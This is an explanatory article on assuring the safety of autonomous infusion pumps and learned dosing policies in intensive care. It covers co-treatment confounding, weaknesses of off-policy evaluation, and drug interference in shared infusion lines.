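# Assuring the safety of autonomous medical systems that work alongside other devices and clinicians

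## What safety assurance means for a patient on several pumps

Autonomous medical systems are devices and programs that make treatment decisions, such as changing the dose of a drug, without direct human control. Safety assurance means making such a system safe and giving other people good reason to believe that it is. For a simple device, most of that work concerns the device itself. A device that sets doses in an intensive care unit is harder to assure because other machines and a changing group of nurses and doctors treat the same patient at the same time, so its safety depends partly on things its manufacturer neither makes nor controls.

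Infusion pumps, which push drugs and fluids into a vein at a controlled rate, are a good case for studying the problem, and there are good reasons to automate them. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, which cause more than 700 deaths. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) draws on studies that found errors in giving a drug to be about five times as likely with intravenous doses as with others.

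### One patient, four pumps

The patient is 68 years old, has type 2 diabetes, and has developed sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to an infection) after pneumonia. The case comes from a project on autonomous infusion pumps in intensive care, which the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* page summarises. The project's scenario deals with insulin alone. A patient this ill would usually need more, so suppose that a ventilator and four pumps stand by the bed:

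- Insulin lowers blood sugar, which severe illness tends to raise. Too much insulin can lower it far enough to injure the brain.
- Propofol is a sedative that lets the patient tolerate the ventilator. It also tends to lower blood pressure.
- Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in the United States) narrows the blood vessels and so raises blood pressure.
- Fluids fill the circulation, which also raises blood pressure, but a patient can have too much of them.

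Nurses load the syringes, change rates and give extra doses by hand. Doctors write and revise prescriptions. The insulin pump draws on an electronic record of prescriptions and test results, and cannot account for anything missing from that record. If a doctor injects a drug and nobody enters it, the pump carries on as if the injection had not happened. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019) warn in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* that the results could be catastrophic.

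Sujan and colleagues note in their 2022 study that intensive care patients can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once, so four pumps is a modest number. Six infusions make 15 pairs that might interact, and twelve make 66, not counting the drugs that staff give by hand.

### How much each pump does by itself

The propofol and fluid pumps deliver the rate a nurse enters. With modern "smart" pumps, staff still choose the dose, but the pump also checks the identity of the drug and the patient. These checks put smart pumps at level 2 on the scale from 0 to 5 that Sujan and colleagues adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

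The noradrenaline pump in the example adjusts its dose to a target. It is a closed-loop controller, meaning a device that measures a bodily variable and alters treatment to bring that variable to a set point. Here the variable is mean arterial pressure, roughly the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and a doctor has chosen a set point of 85 mmHg. (That is high for sepsis; this patient has lived with high blood pressure for years.) Several of the controllers that Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* use a form of proportional–integral–derivative control. In its textbook version the pump repeatedly computes

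rate = K₁ × e + K₂ × (e accumulated over time) + K₃ × (how fast e is changing)

where e is the set point minus the measured pressure, and the three K's are constants that fix how strongly the pump responds. If the pressure is 75 mmHg, e is 10 and the first term raises the rate at once. The second term grows for as long as the pressure stays low, and it keeps the drug running after the pressure has reached the target. The third term eases the rate down when the pressure is already climbing quickly, which helps to prevent an overshoot.

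This formula does not include the cause of the low pressure. Internal bleeding, a recent increase in propofol and a kinked noradrenaline line can all produce an e of 10. Each needs different treatment, but the controller responds to all three by pumping faster.

The insulin pump goes further because it may depart from guidelines, which corresponds to level 5 on the same scale. Once barcode checks of the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe agree, it programs itself and starts without final human confirmation. It takes the hospital's insulin protocol as a starting point, reads blood sugar continuously from a sampling device in a central vein, estimates how much insulin the patient needs, and changes the rate before blood sugar drifts. The infusion rate has programmed limits, but within them the pump may end up following a protocol that no committee wrote. In the manual process, a nurse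 checks around 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the pump with a button, and adjusts the rate as the written protocol indicates.

The noradrenaline pump and the insulin pump both take decisions "free from direct human control", which makes them autonomous in the sense used in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). They differ in how much control has passed from people to the pump. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats autonomy as a spectrum and places advisory systems, which make a recommendation but leave the decision to a person, at the lower end.

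Their clinical example is one such adviser, the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline) for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states. For each state, it recommends one of five dose levels of fluid and one of five of vasopressor, giving 25 possible combinations. A reinforcement learning program, which scores actions by the outcomes that tend to follow them, derived these recommendations from the records of past intensive care patients. A treatment rule derived from data in this way is called a learned policy. The AI Clinician's policy stays fixed once training ends, but the insulin pump's rule keeps changing at the bedside. Testing the pump before use therefore examines a somewhat different rule from the one that will later set the dose.

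### Hazards without a fault

A hazard is a source of harm, such as an insulin infusion that continues at full rate after a nurse has stopped the patient's feed. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after every measure to reduce it.

In the insulin example, the patient's blood sugar may fall dangerously low even when the sensor, the motor and everything else work properly. Established safety standards do not always cover such cases. Burton and colleagues point out that the main functional safety standard for road vehicles covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and that automated driving needs further methods for a system that works as built but still does the wrong thing. Pumps that choose doses need such methods for the same reason.

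A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, and it explains why people should accept the residual risk. The definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". Evidence that an insulin pump is safe for someone who is awake, eating and at home therefore does not show that it is safe for someone who is sedated, septic and on noradrenaline.

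A system can be "safe" and still carry some risk. Nurses adjusting insulin by hand make mistakes too, and an autonomous pump could remove some of those while introducing others. Hawkins and colleagues don't specify how to weigh the errors removed against those introduced; their method takes an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input.

### The semantic gap

People want the insulin pump to keep this patient's blood sugar at a level that does no harm while the sepsis is treated. The pump needs a more exact specification, such as "keep glucose between 7.8 and 10.0 mmol/L", the target range in a 2026 hospital study, *Endocrinologist-led glucose management in the emergency ICU*. On most days, meeting the specification also achieves what people want. But when glucose is in range and falling fast just after the feed has stopped, a clinician would count that as trouble, while a pump that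 met the specification might not respond.

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the specification contains. They trace it to three causes, all of which are present in this case.

A ward is an open environment, too varied and changeable for designers to specify every combination of circumstances in advance. The unit in the 2022 study by Sujan and colleagues has 16 beds, about 35 medical staff and 100 nurses, and it treats 1,300 patients a year, so each bed gets a new patient every four or five days on average. Treatments and bacteria also change, and doctors disagree about how much to rely on fluids and how much on vasopressors when treating sepsis. Burton and colleagues add that what a patient receives can differ from what the doctor advised, since the bedside nurse has some authority and directly controls the infusions.

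The AI Clinician uses only what staff have entered in the electronic record, and its output depends on the patient's present state, not on how the patient got there. When clinicians prescribe, doses of fluid and vasopressor tend to change little from one hour to the next, which may well be good for patients. A system without memory lacks this steadiness unless its designers add it, and they will add it only if somebody realises it is a requirement.

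A nurse who adjusts insulin does more than apply the protocol. The nurse may also notice that the feed is off, repeat a test that gave a strange reading, or ask a doctor whether a new steroid will raise the patient's blood sugar. Nobody needed to write these habits down while a nurse set the dose, but once the pump sets it, designers must specify them or they will be lost. The nurse's job also changes from controlling the infusion to supervising the system that controls it. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not fully solve these problems. Burton and colleagues observe that a clinician who forms an independent opinion each time gets little use from an advisory system, while one who accepts its output blindly is no longer treating it as advice.

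When nobody can write the rule for how a system should behave, a machine learning program may be able to find one in the data. Burton and colleagues argue that the manufacturer then no longer has to specify the behaviour in full, but has to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended, even though the learned rule is hard to inspect.

The available remedies mostly work by asking less of the system, and they have costs of their own. The AI Clinician's designers kept its task manageable by limiting the information it uses. But patients lose fluid through sweat and breath that no device records, and a system confined to recorded numbers may suggest more fluid for someone whom a doctor at the bedside can see is already "waterlogged". (The same three causes also make it harder to say who is morally responsible for harm and who must pay for it.)

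### What is in use in 2026

Closed-loop drug delivery is ordinary treatment for diabetes outside hospital. In an automated insulin delivery system, an algorithm uses glucose sensor readings to adjust the dose from a pump, though users generally still have to enter their meals. The American Diabetes Association's *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Insulin Pumps* (2025) names these systems as the preferred way to give insulin in type 1 diabetes, for people who can use the device alone or with a caregiver. The association's 2026 standards extend the preference to people with type 2 diabetes who already take several injections a day or use a pump, according to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*.

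Hospitals have moved more slowly. Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, report three randomised trials in which automated delivery kept hospital patients in the target glucose range for an extra 20 to 30 percentage points of the time. However, they limit their recommendations to patients who are not critically ill, and they advise against these systems when impaired consciousness keeps a patient from taking part in diabetes care. Their recommendations therefore do not cover a patient like the one with four pumps.

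Staff still control insulin infusions in intensive care. *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, a 2026 survey, describes continuous intravenous insulin as the standard approach and emphasizes its heavy nursing workload. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients* (2025) reports that glucose is usually tested at the bedside once an hour.

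Randomised trials of closed-loop blood pressure control have been small. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found six, with 215 patients in total. Compared with manual adjustment, the controllers increased the share of time in the target range by about 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and reduced the share with low pressure by about 18 points. They therefore control pressure better, at least during an operation or over the two to four hours that most of the other trials lasted. It is not known whether patients fare better, because the pooled estimate for major adverse events is compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to more than a threefold increase. Only one of the six trials, from 2008, enrolled patients with septic shock, and it measured how quickly they could come off noradrenaline, not how well the controller held their pressure.

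Work on controlling several treatments together is at an earlier stage. One of the six trials paired a vasopressor controller with automated fluids in surgical patients. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* (2026) describes a more ambitious system that manages two vasopressors and fluids at once, which its developers tested in eight anaesthetised dogs. One team designed each of that system's control loops to account for the others, but the pumps around a hospital bed may come from different manufacturers who did not plan for each other's devices.

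Assurance methods have a similar limit. In the July 2026 edition of their guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to consider how an autonomous system interacts with others around it, but they concentrate on one system at a time and do not explicitly deal with several that work together. Assurance for the patient with sepsis has to justify the claim that the insulin pump is safe while the propofol, noradrenaline and fluids are running and nurses and doctors are giving care as they do in practice.

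## Why behaviour learned from past records can fail on the ward

Suppose a manufacturer wants the propofol pump to choose its own rate and has the records of several thousand past patients to learn from. Each record gives the patient's condition, the rate of propofol and the blood pressure an hour later. A program that searches these records for the effect of propofol on blood pressure will find the combined effect of propofol and everything else that staff and devices did in that hour, such as turning up the noradrenaline or giving fluid. These other treatments are called co-treatments.

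### A dose and its co-treatments

Call the patient's condition x, the dose that the program will choose a, the co-treatments b and the outcome y. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(y | x, a) = Σ_b P(y | x, a, b) × P(b | x, a)

The program learns the left side, which is the probability of an outcome for a patient in condition x who receives dose a. The right side is a sum over every possible set of co-treatments. Its first factor describes how such a patient responds to the dose and the co-treatments together. The second describes how often staff gave those co-treatments alongside that dose. If staff habits change, for example because the hospital lets a pump control noradrenaline, the left side changes too. The program's prediction then fails, even though patients' bodies respond to the drugs as before.

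An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that on one ward

change in pressure (mmHg) = 10v − 8s

where v is the change in noradrenaline and s the change in sedative, both in made-up units. The nurses know that sedation lowers pressure, so whenever they raise the sedative they raise noradrenaline as well, and they always set v = 0.8s. The change in pressure is then 10 × 0.8s − 8s = 0. The records show no effect of sedation, and a program trained on them would treat extra sedative as harmless to blood pressure. Beside a noradrenaline pump that holds v fixed, each unit of sedative lowers pressure by 8 mmHg. Three units would take the patient with sepsis from 85 mmHg to 61.

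| Who or what sets noradrenaline (invented figures) | v for one unit of sedative | Change in pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses on the ward that supplied the records | 0.8 | 0 mmHg |
| Nurses on a ward that compensates less | 0.5 | −3 mmHg |
| A pump that holds its rate | 0 | −8 mmHg |

The records are accurate, and blood pressure on that ward did not change when the sedative was increased. The error is to attribute this to the drug rather than to the nurses' work. Noradrenaline also appears to have no effect in these records, because each unit of it came with 1.25 units of sedative.

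More records from the same ward would not help. In this extreme case, giving the program each patient's noradrenaline dose would not help either, because 10v − 8s and 5v − 4s fit the data equally well when v is always 0.8s. The program needs records in which the two doses changed separately. Real nurses are less consistent than those in this example, so such records exist, but many may come from emergencies or from patients who were unusual in some other way.

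The closed-loop noradrenaline pump at this patient's bedside would do better than one that holds its rate, since it speeds up once the pressure falls. It would still act later than the nurses, who raised both drugs together, and at its maximum rate it would behave just like the fixed pump. (Pumps that share a line can also interfere with each other physically, which is a separate problem.)

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a program on intensive care records to decide only when to intubate (put in a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

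One remedy is to have a single policy choose several treatments together. The AI Clinician does this with fluids and vasopressors, and *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* applies the same idea during surgery. But each added treatment leaves fewer records, on average, for each combination. With four treatments instead of two, each at five dose levels, the AI Clinician's 25 combinations would become 625.

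### Other ways for records to mislead

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. One form is a change in which treatments clinicians usually give together. Several other problems can look the same at the bedside but need different remedies.

One reason learned behaviour can fail is that the patients change. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) sets requirements for a learned glucose predictor in type 1 diabetes, and gives meals and exercise as examples of outside factors the predictor must cope with. A sedated patient with sepsis does not exercise, and their glucose depends on the infection, a tube feed and perhaps a steroid. Patient populations and clinical practice often change together. During the first wave of COVID-19, such changes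 altered the pattern of sepsis alerts at hospitals, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Records also leave out things that staff could see. A nurse may notice that a patient's skin has turned cold and mottled, and a doctor may raise the noradrenaline for that reason. If nobody records the state of the skin, patients in the data who got more noradrenaline died more often than others who looked the same on paper. Statisticians call this confounding. It makes the learned effect of the drug wrong even on the ward that supplied the records, unlike the prediction in the invented example, which failed only elsewhere.

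Records of end-of-life care are dangerous to learn from. When staff stop vasopressors because further treatment is futile, a program may learn to copy the withdrawal. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes this risk. The AI Clinician's designers anticipated it and excluded patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data and who died within the next 24 hours.

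Even the recorded dose can be wrong, because staff may chart a drug late or enter it incorrectly, and the patient may not get the dose the doctor ordered. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) describes these problems and presents a method that uses the patient's next recorded condition to help infer what the patient received. The method depends on several assumptions, including that the charted treatment is more informative than a random guess, and that the drug actually given and the patient's current condition together account for any link between the charted treatment and the patient's next condition. The second assumption would fail if, for instance, late charting were more common during crises that the recorded condition did not capture.

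A deployed system's success can also spoil the data that later systems learn from. Suppose a program flags a patient as likely to die, staff step in and the patient survives. The record now links the warning signs to survival. A program retrained on such records will underestimate how serious the signs are.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) estimates the size of this effect by simulation, using 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, and the simulation varied how often clinicians acted on a prediction and how well their action worked. Every model had to identify 90% of the patients who would have the outcome. The study measured damage mostly by specificity, the share of patients without the outcome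 whom a model correctly does not flag.

| What the simulated hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrained a mortality model once, after using it | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Built a mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use | It lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The last row comes closest to the patient with four pumps. Nobody retrained either model, yet each did worse because staff were acting on the other's predictions. The simulation covers yes-or-no predictions, not doses, and the wide ranges reflect assumptions about clinicians' behaviour that no hospital can check in advance. No method of updating the models worked in every simulated case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid, who co-wrote the study,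 says he wants hospitals to keep track of which patients a prediction has affected. For pumps, the equivalent would be a record of who or what chose each dose.

### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 80% of 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, in these steps:

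1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's stay, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps. For each step they extracted the 48 variables, which include vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors given.
2. A clustering program sorted these snapshots into groups of similar patients, which became the 750 states. Death and discharge were two further states.
3. For each step they took the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. The five levels for each drug are none and four bands that split the other doses into quarters.
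4. They counted how often patients in each state who received each combination moved to each other state, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They scored survival as +100 and death within 90 days as −100. The program then worked out which combination in each state gave the highest expected score in the long run.

The resulting policy gives more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors did. The test data covered 79,073 admissions to 128 other units. Patients in these data were on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% they would have been under the policy.

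The co-treatment formula applies to the counts in step 4. Sedatives, antibiotics and ventilator settings are not among the 25 choices, so each count averages over whatever the Boston staff did with them during the next four hours. A dose of propofol, the drop in blood pressure that followed and the noradrenaline that corrected it can also all occur within one four-hour step, which is recorded as an average pressure and a highest dose, without the order of events. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019) agree in this reply to critics that four hours is "quite coarse", and call it an initial compromise between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes.

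### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

The best test of such a policy would be to follow it for some patients, give others standard care and compare the results. Burton and colleagues explain that this is hard to do because the advice might be dangerous, and staff who think a recommendation unwise may no longer be willing to let a trial decide a patient's treatment. The AI Clinician's designers therefore used off-policy evaluation, which uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how well a policy would perform.

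The usual technique is importance sampling. It gives each past patient a weight,

w = product over all steps of (chance that the new policy gives the recorded dose) ÷ (chance that clinicians gave it)

and then averages the patients' outcomes using these weights. Suppose clinicians chose between a low and a high dose equally often, and the new policy always picks the high one. A patient who got the high dose at all of three steps has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and stands in for seven others who did not. A patient who got a low dose even once has a weight of zero. With 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would count.

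Much the same happens with real data. Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's designers, learned a sepsis policy from the same Boston database, also with 750 states. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test set had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, so the evaluation of the policy depended on a few people with short stays. Even a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

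The patients whose treatment happened to match the policy can also be unusually healthy. With one of the estimators, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every alternative, because only patients who needed neither count towards its score. The AI Clinician's critics found the same result. Komorowski and colleagues replied that their own policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so its score cannot come from untreated patients. That answers the specific criticism, but it does not show that the patients who matched their policy were typical.

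The designers also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it chose the recommended dose 99% of the time and another dose 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, though patients whose treatment differed from the policy get very little weight. On the scale from −100 to +100, the AI Clinician's estimated value in the test data was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians.

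Their other evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted this relationship for their policy, for one that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three graphs had the same U shape, with the fewest deaths where actual and recommended doses agreed, and the three graphs for vasopressors were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are small compared with the doses these patients get, so the gap between the actual and the recommended dose mainly measures how ill the patient was.

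The learned policy also depends on how patients are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points, keeping the data and the learning method the same. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

None of these checks would catch a change in co-treatment. The weights correct for differences in the policy's own doses but leave the rest of the care as staff gave it in the records. On the invented ward, an evaluator checking whether more sedation was safe would give extra weight to patients who had received more sedative, find their pressure steady and approve the policy. A larger sample would make the evaluator more confident without revealing the problem.

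### The case for learning from records

Gottesman and colleagues nevertheless defend the use of records. They argue that dismissing records would be like telling a clinician never to learn from colleagues, and that it is unethical not to use data that could improve care. They advise researchers to consider only decisions that clinicians have made often enough to judge, and to keep new policies close to existing practice. A program could then help an ordinary doctor "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

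Komorowski and colleagues make a similar defence. In 513 of the 750 states, the AI Clinician recommends a combination that clinicians chose more than 5% of the time. They also describe it as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. They question whether it would be better simply to control blood pressure well, as a closed-loop pump does, because treatments that improved short-term measurements have sometimes led to worse survival. This is a serious argument for learning from records, which include deaths and recoveries as well as blood pressures.

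They also checked their model by simulating 2.5 million patient histories under the clinicians' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. But both figures describe care in which clinicians chose all the treatments, so the match gives no reason to expect the same accuracy after a pump has taken over one of those treatments.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much a policy's survival rate can depend on staying with common doses. The paper examines ICU-Sepsis, a test built from the Boston records and widely used for learned policies. The test has 713 patient states and 25 dose combinations, or 17,825 pairs. Only 2,238 of those pairs occurred often enough for its makers to estimate what happens next, so they had to assume the outcomes for the rest. If rarely given doses are assumed to work like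 the average of the common ones, a policy that picks doses at random achieves 78% survival, about the same as the clinicians. If they are all assumed to be fatal, the random policy achieves 1% and the clinicians 42%.

The data cannot show which of these assumptions is correct. Without assuming anything about rare doses, Alif and colleagues could settle only 6.6% of the comparisons in which at least one policy uses them. A policy that keeps to common doses gets the same score whatever is assumed about rare ones, which supports the advice to stay close to clinical practice.

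But a common dose can still be part of a rare combination of treatments. On the invented ward, nurses raised the sedative dose every day, but they always changed the noradrenaline dose as well. A rule that allowed only frequently used sedative doses would have permitted the dangerous case, in which the sedative is raised and the noradrenaline is left unchanged.

### Learned dosing since 2025

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, an insulin-dosing policy trained on data from 5,228 patients. It uses more than 70 variables to recommend a dose every hour for the first day after surgery. It estimates the whole range of possible outcomes as well as the average, so that rare episodes of dangerously low glucose are taken into account. In off-policy evaluation, it scored better than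 the treating clinicians in 920 patients from the same database (0.0 against −1.29) and in 649 from other hospitals (−0.63 against −1.02).

Two senior endocrinologists set ideal doses for 20 of these patients using the full record, including what happened later. GLUCOSE used only the data up to each hour. In the 10 patients from the original database, its doses differed from the ideal by 0.9 units on average and the treating clinicians' by 1.97. In the 10 from other hospitals, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24. Two other specialists, who did not know whose doses they were rating, judged GLUCOSE's dosing plans at least as safe as the human ones. These comparisons are more informative than off-policy scores alone, but they measure agreement with experts, and no patient has received GLUCOSE's doses.

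GLUCOSE accounts for vasopressor doses, so it can respond to at least one co-treatment, but it has no information on feeding. Desman and colleagues consider this acceptable because patients eat little or nothing on the first day after heart surgery, and because the effect of a meal appears in later glucose readings. Neither reason is very reassuring for a patient with sepsis, who may be on a tube feed that a nurse stops for a scan. The patient's glucose starts to fall only after the feed stops, when the insulin is already in the blood. Desman and colleagues propose adapting the policy to sepsis, and they want it to run silently alongside normal care and then go through a clinical trial before anyone relies on it.

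In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients in California to learn when to add vasopressin, a second drug to raise blood pressure, for patients already on noradrenaline. They tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

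The finding is not very robust. It lost statistical significance when the time steps were two hours instead of one, and also when all parts of the score counted equally. Changing how heavily the program discounts later rewards moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1 (no effect). Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*.

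Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that the result could have little to do with vasopressin, because teams that start it early may be watching their patients more closely. Patients who are watched closely also get other care, such as a quicker response to a falling pressure, which a pump that starts vasopressin early would not provide. They calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result only if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by more than 45%. Closer attention from the team might plausibly have effects that large.

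In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found a source of error that this kind of calculation does not cover. Recent studies had reported learned policies that beat doctors by 10% to 32%. Rhee tested five families of learning method and 14 ways of scoring outcomes on 44,894 stroke patients, with anti-clotting drugs as the treatment. The final score depended partly on how ill patients were at the start, so drugs that doctors tend to give to milder cases looked effective. Removing that part of the score more than eliminated the apparent improvement. The study concerns a different disease and different drugs, but its method would be worth applying to the sepsis results.

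Researchers still train policies for one drug at a time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one for steroids in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, using the same two public databases that Desman and colleagues used for insulin. Clinicians chose both drugs in those records, and a doctor who started a steroid could warn the nurse to expect higher glucose. If a hospital used both policies for the same patient, each would change the conditions under which the other had learned. Both policies could still pass an off-policy evaluation on the old records, because those records include no patients for whom machines chose both drugs.

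## How pumps interfere with one another through the line and the body

Pumps that follow simple, hand-written rules can also interfere with one another, both in the tubing before the drugs reach the patient and in the body afterwards. This can happen even when every pump is delivering exactly the rate on its display.

### Drugs that share a line

Each line into a vein can cause an infection or a clot, so staff insert as few as they can and connect several pumps to the same one. Some catheters have two or three separate channels, but a patient on 6 to 12 infusions needs more than that, so the drugs meet at a junction and flow through the same channel into the bloodstream. *Bedside visualisation tool for prediction of deviation from intended dosage* (Gevers, Konings and colleagues, 2023) calls the volume between this junction and the bloodstream the "dead volume".

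The dead volume contains a mixture that the pumps made a little earlier, at the rates they were running then. If one pump speeds up, it pushes this old mixture into the vein faster, including any other drug in it. For a drug whose own pump keeps a constant rate,

delivery during the disturbance = set rate × (new total flow ÷ old total flow)

and the disturbance lasts for a time equal to the dead volume divided by the new total flow.

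Suppose a patient's noradrenaline runs at 2 mL/h and joins a fluid infusion running at 18 mL/h, and the shared part of the line has a dead volume of 1 mL. A tenth of the mixture is noradrenaline solution. A nurse then raises the fluid rate to 78 mL/h and later turns it back down.

| Stage (invented figures) | Total flow | Noradrenaline solution reaching the patient | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 mL/h | 2 mL/h | Steady |
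| Just after the fluid goes up | 80 mL/h | 8 mL/h | 45 seconds |
| Once the old mixture has gone | 80 mL/h | 2 mL/h | Steady |
| Just after the fluid goes back down | 20 mL/h | 0.5 mL/h | 3 minutes |

The patient gets four times the intended dose and later a quarter of it, while the noradrenaline pump shows 2 mL/h throughout.

*An Inadvertent Bolus of Norepinephrine* (Fazio, Blackmon and Doroy, 2021) describes a larger disturbance in a 64-year-old woman two days after heart surgery. Her blood pressure was 98/59 mmHg, and she was due to receive 250 mL of fluid. Someone connected the fluid bag to the line that held her noradrenaline, and about 160 micrograms of the drug went in over 15 minutes. Her pressure peaked at 271/161. It returned to its earlier level about 15 minutes after staff stopped the infusion, but later fell as low as 54/38, and she needed more fluid and vasopressor. She recovered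 and went home.

The patient received an average of about 11 micrograms of noradrenaline a minute over the 15 minutes, which is within the usual range, but most of it probably arrived in a much shorter burst. Noradrenaline has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so blood pressure quickly rises and falls with the rate of delivery. Fazio and colleagues note that smart pumps, which check the programmed dose, do not address the risks of running several infusions together.

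### Delays, and what they do to a controller

The dead volume also delays intended changes. Lovich, Doles and Peterfreund (2005), in *The impact of carrier flow rate and infusion set dead-volume*, derived equations for this delay and tested them with a blue dye. The delay is proportional to the dead volume and shrinks as the total flow rises. With 2 mL of dead volume and a total flow of 4 mL/h, for example, a new dose takes half an hour to arrive.

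In the example with 1 mL of dead volume, suppose the noradrenaline controller doubles its rate from 2 to 4 mL/h because the patient's blood pressure has dropped. For nearly three minutes the patient receives only 2.2 mL/h of the drug, because the line still holds the weaker mixture. Blood pressure stays low, and the second term of the controller's formula, which adds up the error over time, keeps growing. By the time the stronger mixture arrives, the pump may be running too fast.

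A second experiment measured the effect in pigs (Lovich, Pezone and colleagues, 2015, *Infusion system carrier flow perturbations and dead-volume*). The animals received noradrenaline at 3 mL/h with a carrier (a plain fluid that moves the drug along the line) at 10 mL/h. Stopping the carrier lowered drug delivery and blood pressure at once. Both recovered before the carrier restarted in lines with a small dead volume, but not in lines with a large one. Restarting the carrier after ten minutes caused a surge of drug.

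The researchers also added a second infusion of 50 mL over ten minutes to the same channel, raising the total flow from 13 to 313 mL/h. By the simple formula above, this would cause a 24-fold surge in noradrenaline lasting only about 12 seconds for each millilitre of dead volume. They found an initial burst of drug, and the pigs' hearts contracted more strongly. After the second infusion ended, drug delivery and blood pressure fell over several minutes. The larger dead volume made the burst bigger and slowed the recovery of drug delivery.

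Fluid in the middle of a narrow tube moves at twice the average speed, so a new drug starts to arrive in half the time given by the formula, and the change is gradual. A syringe's rubber plunger also compresses slightly under pressure, so when one pump speeds up on a thin catheter, some of its fluid can push back into the other pump's tubing, and the patient gets too much of the other drug followed by too little. According to Gevers and colleagues, valves that stop backflow do not prevent these errors.

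Thirty-two doctors and nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit tried to predict how changing one pump's speed would affect the other drug. With an ordinary catheter, 41% were wrong about the effect of speeding the pump up, and 47% were wrong about the effect of slowing it down. Many expected no change at all. With a very thin catheter, nobody was right. These clinicians worked with shared lines every day, so it would be unwise to count on a nurse to notice and correct the problem.

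An automatic fluid pump could worsen this interference. Suppose a controller gives fluid whenever blood pressure is low, and the fluid shares a line with noradrenaline. The first burst of fluid pushes extra noradrenaline into the vein, and the pressure jumps. The controller then cuts the fluid, as designed. The line now holds a dilute, slow-moving mixture, so the patient gets too little noradrenaline, the pressure drops and the controller gives fluid again. In the recorded data, the patient would appear to respond strongly to fluid, even though most of the response came from the noradrenaline.

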